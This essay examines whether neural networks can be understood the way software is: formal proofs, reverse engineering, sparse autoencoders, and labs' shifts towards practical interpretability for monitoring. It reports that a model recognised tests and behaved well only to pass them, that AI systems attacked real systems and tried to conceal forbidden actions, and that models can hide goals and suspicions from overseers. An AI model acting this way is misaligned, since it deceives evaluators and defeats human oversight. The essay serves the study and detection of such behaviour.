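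The proofs are about 180 million lines long. At the seL4 team's pace of roughly 10,000 lines per person-year, they would have taken 18,000 person-years, although a machine may write longer proofs than people would. The guarantees are narrower than seL4's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 ways into the libraries and hold for a simplified model of the computer. Most of them establish that a program doesn't crash, not that its answers are right. Claude went further with zlib, a compression program in the Linux kernel, and proved that it follows its published standard.

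*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof about a complete program running on Linux, including the standard library compiled into it. Experts guided the models that helped build the proof.

Python is a harder case because it has no precise written definition, and in practice it means whatever the program CPython does. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents copied 4,071 of CPython's functions into Lean, tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proved theorems about the copies. The work covers 16% of CPython and is 613,318 lines long, but it led to 418 bug reports, so an exact account of a messy system can be useful without being short.

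As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in specifications matter more. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to translate the deliberately false statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into Lean. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises people to test AI-written Lean code before they rely on it.

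In terms of the five grades of understanding, this work establishes that programs have particular properties, often without giving anyone an explanation they could follow. With networks, the harder part would be stating the property. Nobody has defined "deceives its user" in terms of weights and activations as exactly as "crash" is defined in terms of what a processor does. Until someone does, making proofs easier will help mainly with simpler properties, such as whether a small change to an image can alter the network's answer.

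### Programs without source code

Reverse engineers study compiled programs whose source code they don't have. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program that never had source code. Features are like variables, activations are like the program's current state, and the architecture is like the processor. Olah suspects that any interesting network is harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel would be for someone who knew nothing about it, but thinks it may still be possible.

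Compiling a program removes its comments and most of its names, and turns loops and conditions into jumps between numbered addresses. To recover the structure, an analyst first uses a disassembler, which translates the machine code into readable processor instructions. Other tools follow the jumps and calls to divide the instructions into functions. A decompiler then tracks each value from where the program computes it to where the program uses it, and writes an approximate version of the source code.

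The names are still missing. The analyst might find a function that adds up n numbers and divides by n, and name it "average". If the numbers come from a thermometer, the analyst can rename it "average temperature", which helps to explain the functions that call it. Error messages, familiar library functions and requests to the operating system are other starting points. Analysts can also pause the program while it runs, change a value and see what happens.

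Olah recommends working outwards from small parts of a network in much the same way. Researchers understood the curve detectors in InceptionV1 well enough to write replacements for them by hand. But a network offers fewer starting points than a program, because its weights don't have fixed meanings that an analyst can look up, as a program's instructions do. At the outset, only the network's inputs and outputs have known meanings.

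Compiled programs have something like polysemantic neurons. To save space, a compiler may use the same register for a counter at one moment and an address at another. Analysts separate the two uses by following the register's values over time. Superposition is harder to untangle because the overlap happens at a single moment.

### Code that someone has deliberately scrambled

Some programmers obfuscate their code to keep others from understanding it. They might add a branch that depends on whether x² + x is even, where x is a whole number. It always is, because x² + x = x(x + 1) and one of two neighbouring whole numbers is even. A tool that doesn't detect this has to analyse a branch that never runs. Programmers can also break a program's steps apart and route them through one central loop, or translate the program into a private instruction set that the analyst must decode first.

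In 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscation method can turn every program into one that reveals nothing beyond its outputs. But in 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed that a weaker form of obfuscation is possible under well-studied assumptions. If two programs of equal length always give the same outputs, their obfuscated versions are practically impossible to tell apart, so nobody could discover which of two algorithms the original used.

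Analysts often succeed against the obfuscation they meet in practice. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, did no damage on most of the machines it infected, so tests on an ordinary computer would not have triggered the sabotage. Symantec's researchers worked out from its compiled code that it looked for industrial motors running at between 807 and 1,210 cycles per second and then changed their speed. Those frequencies suggested centrifuges for enriching uranium. Safety researchers hope to find rare and dangerous behaviours in neural networks in a similar way, by reading the mechanism.

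Ordinary training isn't designed to hide how a network works, so there is no particular reason to expect networks to be as hard to understand as the best obfuscated programs, though it isn't designed to make them easy to understand either.

### Modules

Programmers divide software into modules so that people can work on it separately. David Parnas recommended in 1972 that each module should hide one design decision from the rest of the program. Someone can then use the module that handles dates without knowing how it stores them. Neural networks aren't trained to have modules like these. They are trained to lower the error, and a computation spread over a thousand places lowers it just as well as the same computation in one place. This is the most important difference between understanding software and understanding a neural network, because modules let developers rely on short descriptions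 of code they haven't read.

Trained networks have some modular structure. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues measured how well neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Trained networks typically divided better than networks with random starting weights.

However, such a group does not necessarily have its own function. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for the weights that each part of a task depends on. They found some specialisation but little reuse. A network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers learned addition twice, whereas a programmer would have written it once.

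Language models can reuse the same parts for different tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) compared two circuits in a version of GPT-2. One picks out the right name in a sentence, and the other picks the colour of an object from a list. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. The model was poor at the colour task, but when the researchers adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the name task, its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Programmers often make repairs like this. But if two behaviours share most of their parts, a change meant for one can also damage the other.

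Modules are also less independent of one another in real software than in textbooks. Klein and colleagues note that the parts of an operating-system kernel usually depend heavily on one another, but they still completed their proof.

### Krueger's cars and elephants

If interpretable parts are useful, people could try to build AI systems out of them from the start. *Cars and Elephants* (Krueger, 2022) compares this to repairing a broken car, and mechanistic interpretability to making an elephant into a safe vehicle. Krueger argues that if networks really consist of simple, modular circuits that people can understand, people should also be more optimistic about engineering modular systems directly. The main alternative Krueger has in mind is neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

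In the comments, John Wentworth replied that the rules are only as good as the connection between their symbols and the world. A rule about people doesn't help if the network applies the symbol for "person" to the wrong things, and Wentworth thinks checking this requires interpretability. Krueger answered that a better theory of training, or experiments, might also give confidence that the network applies the symbols correctly.

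LawrenceC, another commenter, objected that nobody knows how to build a car that can do what GPT-3 does, but conceded that researchers had not yet fully recovered from a large network any algorithm that people couldn't have written more easily themselves. Neel Nanda thought people might be able to recognise a network's parts and see how they fit together without being able to design and assemble them. The adding network supports Nanda's view, because few programmers would choose to add whole numbers with cosines, yet people could follow the method once they had found it.

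Koen Holtman compared a network to a program that an amateur had adjusted until it passed every test. He wrote that software engineers had long ago given up trying to prove such code safe and preferred to design for safety from the start. The work on 123 existing libraries has weakened this argument, since machines can now prove at least simple properties of code that nobody designed for verification. But programmers had divided that code into functions, which a network doesn't have.

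In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, a follow-up post, Krueger wrote that the two approaches start from opposite ends of the same problem. A reader pointed out that even a large, well-documented program can have bugs and interactions that its developers didn't foresee. Krueger agreed that such a system would need testing, but thought the main obstacle was people's limited ability to comprehend an explanation of something so complex, and saw no reason why reverse engineering would overcome it more easily. Experience with software supports Krueger. Linux has source code, comments and thousands of living developers, but people still understand it only in parts.

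### One program in four forms

Researchers could measure how far the parallel between software and neural networks holds by giving analysts the same program in four forms: an ordinary compiled program, an obfuscated one, a network built by hand to carry out the program's steps, and a network trained to imitate its outputs. Without telling the analysts what the program does, the researchers would record how long they take to explain it and how well they predict the effects of new interventions. For simple programs, the third form could be made with existing tools that translate a program into a transformer's weights.

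If the hand-built network took much longer to understand than the compiled program, the difficulty would come from the format of neural networks. If the trained network took much longer than the hand-built one, the added difficulty would come from training. If the trained network took even longer than the obfuscated program, experience with ordinary software would be a poor reason for optimism. The programs would have to range from a few steps to thousands, since the difference might appear only in large ones.

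Naur's idea of a theory suggests a second experiment. One team would explain part of a language model, then receive an unexpected request to change the model's behaviour. The team would choose an edit to the weights, predict what else it would change, and then make it. Another team would do the same with an unfamiliar program of similar complexity. The researchers would also replace parts of each system with handwritten versions, as was done with the curve detectors. If the replacements worked and the side effects stayed few as models grew, people could divide up the work of understanding a network as they do with an operating system. If every edit had effects all over the network, each explanation would depend on all the others, and short descriptions of the parts would not be enough.

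## Does the record of interpretability research support the sceptics?

Researchers have been trying for more than a decade to write short descriptions of the parts of networks. Two of the best-known teams no longer treat a complete set of these descriptions as their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced this change in December 2025, and Anthropic's team described a similar one in December 2026. A sceptic could say that the people with the best access to large networks tried to understand them and gave up.

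The strength of this argument depends on how much success we should have expected by now. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that people can and cannot explain large networks, then learns that ten years of work have produced little. Suppose they also think that, if explanation is possible, there was an 80% chance of much better results by now. Their confidence that it is impossible should then rise from 50% to 83%. If they put that chance at 20%, their confidence should rise only to 56%. The lower expectation seems more reasonable for language models, since researchers have had capable ones to study only since about 2020, and those models have kept changing.

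### Five disappointing methods

In their AI Frontiers essay of May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, generates images like those that researchers used to study the cat and car neuron. Typical images were often too strange for anyone to name what they showed.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's decision. In one test, the maps hardly changed when researchers replaced the weights of whole layers with random numbers.
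- In 2021, researchers found a clear theme in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model. When they switched to a different collection of text, the theme disappeared.
- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handle one task. Those parts did worse after a slight change in the task's format.
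- Sparse autoencoders lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from mechanistic interpretability have been close to zero, and that AI safety plans should assume it will not work.

Some of these failures reveal little about networks. If a saliency map looks the same for trained and random weights, it can't show what the network learned or whether it has an explanation. If Cammarata is right about that neuron, the fault in feature visualisation may have been in the images. The Chinchilla study is better evidence for the sceptics. Its methods did find something in a large model, but the study took months and covered only one version of one task. Potts accepts that current methods may never deliver the insights people need, and treats that as a reason to look for better ones.

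The list also leaves out Nanda's adding network and the look-ahead in Leela, which researchers had partly explained by 2024. Both networks are far smaller than a leading language model, so Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly answer that neither success has made a leading model safer.

They propose studying representations instead, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons. They point out that a model often keeps most of its behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. In representation engineering, researchers find a pattern that goes with a concept such as honesty, then amplify or suppress it. Hendrycks's group has used this approach to make models more honest and harder to attack, and to make them "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

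Controlling a model without knowing the mechanism has its own risks. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Partly by looking at individual neurons, they found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The models' scores on a test of that knowledge had fallen, so someone who looked only at the scores would have thought the methods had worked.

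### Sparse autoencoders against a simple baseline

The last item on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list comes from *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2025. They wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't, so they tried using them to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with 9 billion weights.

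The training set contained 4,046 requests. Some of the harmful ones came with a jailbreak, a text meant to trick the model into complying. Some harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. A further 3,850 requests, which came from different collections and used different tricks, tested whether a detector had learned to recognise harmful intent or only text that looked like the training examples.

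The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation in one layer by a number fitted to labelled examples and adds up the results. It ranked harmful requests above harmless ones in essentially every pair from the original collections and in about 99.9% of pairs from the new ones. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

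Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a detector built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. They were partly right, because the features exposed such a pattern in their own data. One of the best features for separating the two groups seemed to detect question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected the data before the final comparison, which probably helped the probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple methods can find such flaws about as well. It also reports finding no way of adding autoencoders to a set of baselines that consistently improved on the baselines alone.

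Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment showed. He argued that a detector limited to a few concepts might not work better on new data, even if an autoencoder split the activations perfectly into concepts people understand, because "harmful intent" might not depend on only a few of them. Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that the probing result was only one of several reasons for changing course. He said that other practical tests had also failed, the features had many defects, and the few successes seemed contrived.

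Marks's objection is sound, but it doesn't cover another of the team's results. When Smith and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, its score on new requests fell from 0.999 to about 0.95. The probe could use any combination of activations, so the drop must have come from information the autoencoder had discarded. Goodfire has argued that most published comparisons use clean labels and test data much like the training data, and so may underestimate how useful autoencoders are in practice. That is less of a problem here, because Smith and colleagues deliberately made the test requests different from the training data.

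This evidence doesn't rule out an explanation of how Gemma handles harmful requests. The probe's success shows that the activations contained the relevant information in a form that a weighted sum could extract, but it doesn't show how Gemma computes that information or what later layers do with it.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

After this result, the team put less effort into sparse autoencoders. Nine months later, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said that the team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering in favour of practical problems whose solution would make advanced AI safer.

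Its main example comes from Anthropic. The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had derived it from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without a detailed account of how the model recognises tests. Sparse autoencoders did no better.

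Google DeepMind calls progress in ambitious reverse-engineering disappointing and gives reasons why complete accounts still seem far away. Sparse autoencoders leave errors in their reconstructions that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one component, others can compensate, so the experiment can underestimate that component's role. Today's models also reason at length, use tools and hold long conversations, so a behaviour may depend on many passes through the network.

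The team adds that it can't rule out success with more time and investment, and it doesn't want all such work to stop. It wants research to produce useful results within about ten years, so even a project that was certain to explain every large model by 2060 would be too slow. It particularly values results within two to five years, in case very powerful AI arrives soon.

Some researchers think the team has drawn the wrong lesson. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from the group behind OpenAI's sparse models, argues that the ambitious programme is making plenty of progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, and that knowing a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if researchers judge every method against baselines that ignore a model's internals, the methods that score well will survive, whether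 or not they produce understanding. Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a practical task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers can use their account of a behaviour to predict which small change to a prompt will stop it.

If the change of direction means that fewer people attempt complete accounts, the absence of such accounts in 2030 will be weaker evidence that they are impossible.

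### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's team had a similar aim, which Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update* as fully understanding networks' mechanisms by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how those components interact. In the update, dated December 3, Lindsey says that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

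Many of the reasons concern what safety work now requires. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may miss more. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to this. But Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has been easier, and Anthropic is starting to base monitors for models in use on tools that do this. They are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

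A monitor has to be extremely accurate for that role. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 99% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. Among a million actions, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Investigators could use such a monitor to decide where to look first, but it couldn't block actions automatically without stopping a lot of harmless work.

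### Tracing a single answer

Although nobody has a complete account of a large model, researchers have explained some of what such models do. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from one prompt to its next word. The researchers train a substitute for the model's neurons, made of features like those of a sparse autoencoder. For each prompt, they hold the model's attention fixed and add back whatever the substitute gets wrong, so that the output matches the original model's. The input to each feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the added corrections. The researchers leave out the small contributions to get a graph that a person can study.

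In one prompt, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check this in the model itself, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This achieves the third of the five grades of understanding, explaining one behaviour by the parts that produce it, but only for one prompt at a time. The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even there the graphs show only part of the computation. For example, they don't explain why the model attends to some tokens more than others. An inspector could not rely on a method that fails on most prompts.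 Still, the Sacramento result is hard to reconcile with the view that large models have no mechanisms people can follow.

OpenAI's sparse transformers, from November 2025, reach the same grade more rigorously, because their circuits can do a task on their own and the models fail at it without them. But OpenAI's researchers estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. At that rate, a model that would normally cost $100 million to train would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, said the sparse models were at best about as capable as GPT-1, from 2018. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for leading models. OpenAI's researchers have also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one to help explain the ordinary one, but that work is at an early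 stage.

### Turning activations into text

The tools behind Anthropic's monitors give up some of this rigour to be easy to use on large models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation pattern in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly. Instead, they check how well the second copy can rebuild the original pattern from it.

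The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average pattern and 1 is perfect reconstruction. So even the best descriptions left out about a fifth of the variation.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The descriptions of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. About half the time the rhyme changed as intended, with "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, though some of the new lines were odd. The descriptions had therefore captured something that affects what the model writes,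 but not all of its plan.

Researchers have also used the tool to solve a practical problem. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was giving too much weight to the idea that the user's first language was not English. In one case the user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to training examples with questions translated into English and answers left in the original language. This explained how the network came to behave this way, which is more than explaining a single reply.

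However, the descriptions often contain false details. For example, when a text is about a dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

A more serious problem is that a false description can still produce a good reconstruction. The two copies could develop a private code in which "king" means "dog". *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this possibility on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller language model. Before the main training, the first copy normally learns from Claude's plausible guesses about what an activation might encode. When the researchers used implausible guesses instead, the finished tool reconstructed activations almost as accurately, although 99.3% of its statements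 were implausible. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps had a similar problem, since they could match an algorithm to a network that had learned nothing.

Evidence for a description therefore has to come from somewhere else, as it did when the researchers found the faulty translations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used similar checks for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions mentioned such suspicions more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often after researchers made the tests more realistic. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that these mentions appeared on 26% of problems in one coding test and in under 1% of real conversations. Results like these can help establish that a model has a property, which is the fourth grade, but not that it lacks one, because a description that doesn't mention deception may have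 left it out.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published another way to read out concepts, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each showing how much one output changes when one input increases slightly. The lens takes the slopes from a layer's activations to the model's later computation, averages them over many positions in many texts, and uses the averages to translate the activations into words. For the question about Dallas, a successful reading from a middle layer would include "Texas", although the model never writes it. The paper claimed only that some of the model's internal patterns are analogous to conscious thought as one theory describes it, but Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, notes that many people took it to claim that Claude is conscious.

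Averaging can distort the reading. If a slope is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 at three positions but −9 at a fourth, the average is −1.5, which has the wrong sign for the first three. In October, Anthropic published an improved version that sorts activations into groups, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. A list of these steps partly explains one behaviour, but it leaves out how the model gets from one step to the next.

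### Amodei's forecast

In April 2025, Amodei bet on reliable diagnosis, the fourth grade of understanding, rather than on a complete account. The forecast's deadline falls between 2030 and 2035, so the changes of direction do not refute it, and a focus on monitoring and investigation may even help it come true. Amodei also gave a nearer target, for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Anthropic has little time left to meet that target, and Lindsey doesn't yet trust the monitors as a main defence.

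Interpretability research has made some progress on diagnosis. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and three of the four teams asked to investigate the model found it. Marks, who helped run the exercise, later noted that searching the training data by meaning also worked well, so the result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seemed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since given AI agents the same problem. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the cause more often than agents with other tools, sometimes without access to the training data. This is closer to what Amodei forecast, though finding a planted goal in one model is easier than establishing that a new model has no hidden goal.

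Another hopeful forecast, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), concerns a different grade of understanding. It argues that a theory of how networks learn is already emerging. Its evidence includes simplified networks that people can analyse exactly, patterns that recur across very different networks, and simple laws for quantities such as average error. Such a theory would greatly improve our knowledge of how training produces a network, and might let researchers predict how well a network will perform before they train it. It would not explain why a particular model lied to a particular user. The paper predicts that this theory and mechanistic interpretability will support each other.

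### Impossibility, cost or priorities?

Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic says that a complete account is impossible. Both found that the work was slow and that partial knowledge was already useful, while the need for safety tools became more urgent. Their changes of direction are therefore good evidence that complete accounts take a lot of work, and that these teams have better ways to spend the next few years. They are also evidence against the hope, common around 2023, that sparse autoencoders would soon make models easy to read. They only weakly support the claim that nobody will ever understand large networks.

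Interpretability research may also come to need less human labour. Explaining one of Chinchilla's abilities took people months, but Google DeepMind reports that AI agents can now carry out some investigations of this kind. If a shortage of labour was the main obstacle, progress should speed up.

Researchers could test this by counting again how many prompts attribution graphs explain. They would choose the prompts and define success beforehand, have AI agents do the analysis, and apply the method to several generations of models. If the share explained rose well above a quarter while the models became more capable, the early failures would look like the ordinary difficulties of a young field. If it stayed at a quarter or fell, despite far more labour and better tools, sceptics would have much stronger evidence than a list of abandoned methods.

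Amodei's forecast needs a different test. Auditors would receive 100 models, an unknown number of them with hidden goals planted by methods that the makers of the auditing tools had never seen. They would have to identify the models without hidden goals, and would lose points for false alarms as well as for missed goals. They would also have to do better than auditors who could only talk to the models and search the models' training data. If they succeeded on models as capable as the leading ones, people could diagnose serious problems without fully explaining any network. If they kept failing as models became more capable, there would be good reason to doubt that interpretability will be ready when people need it.
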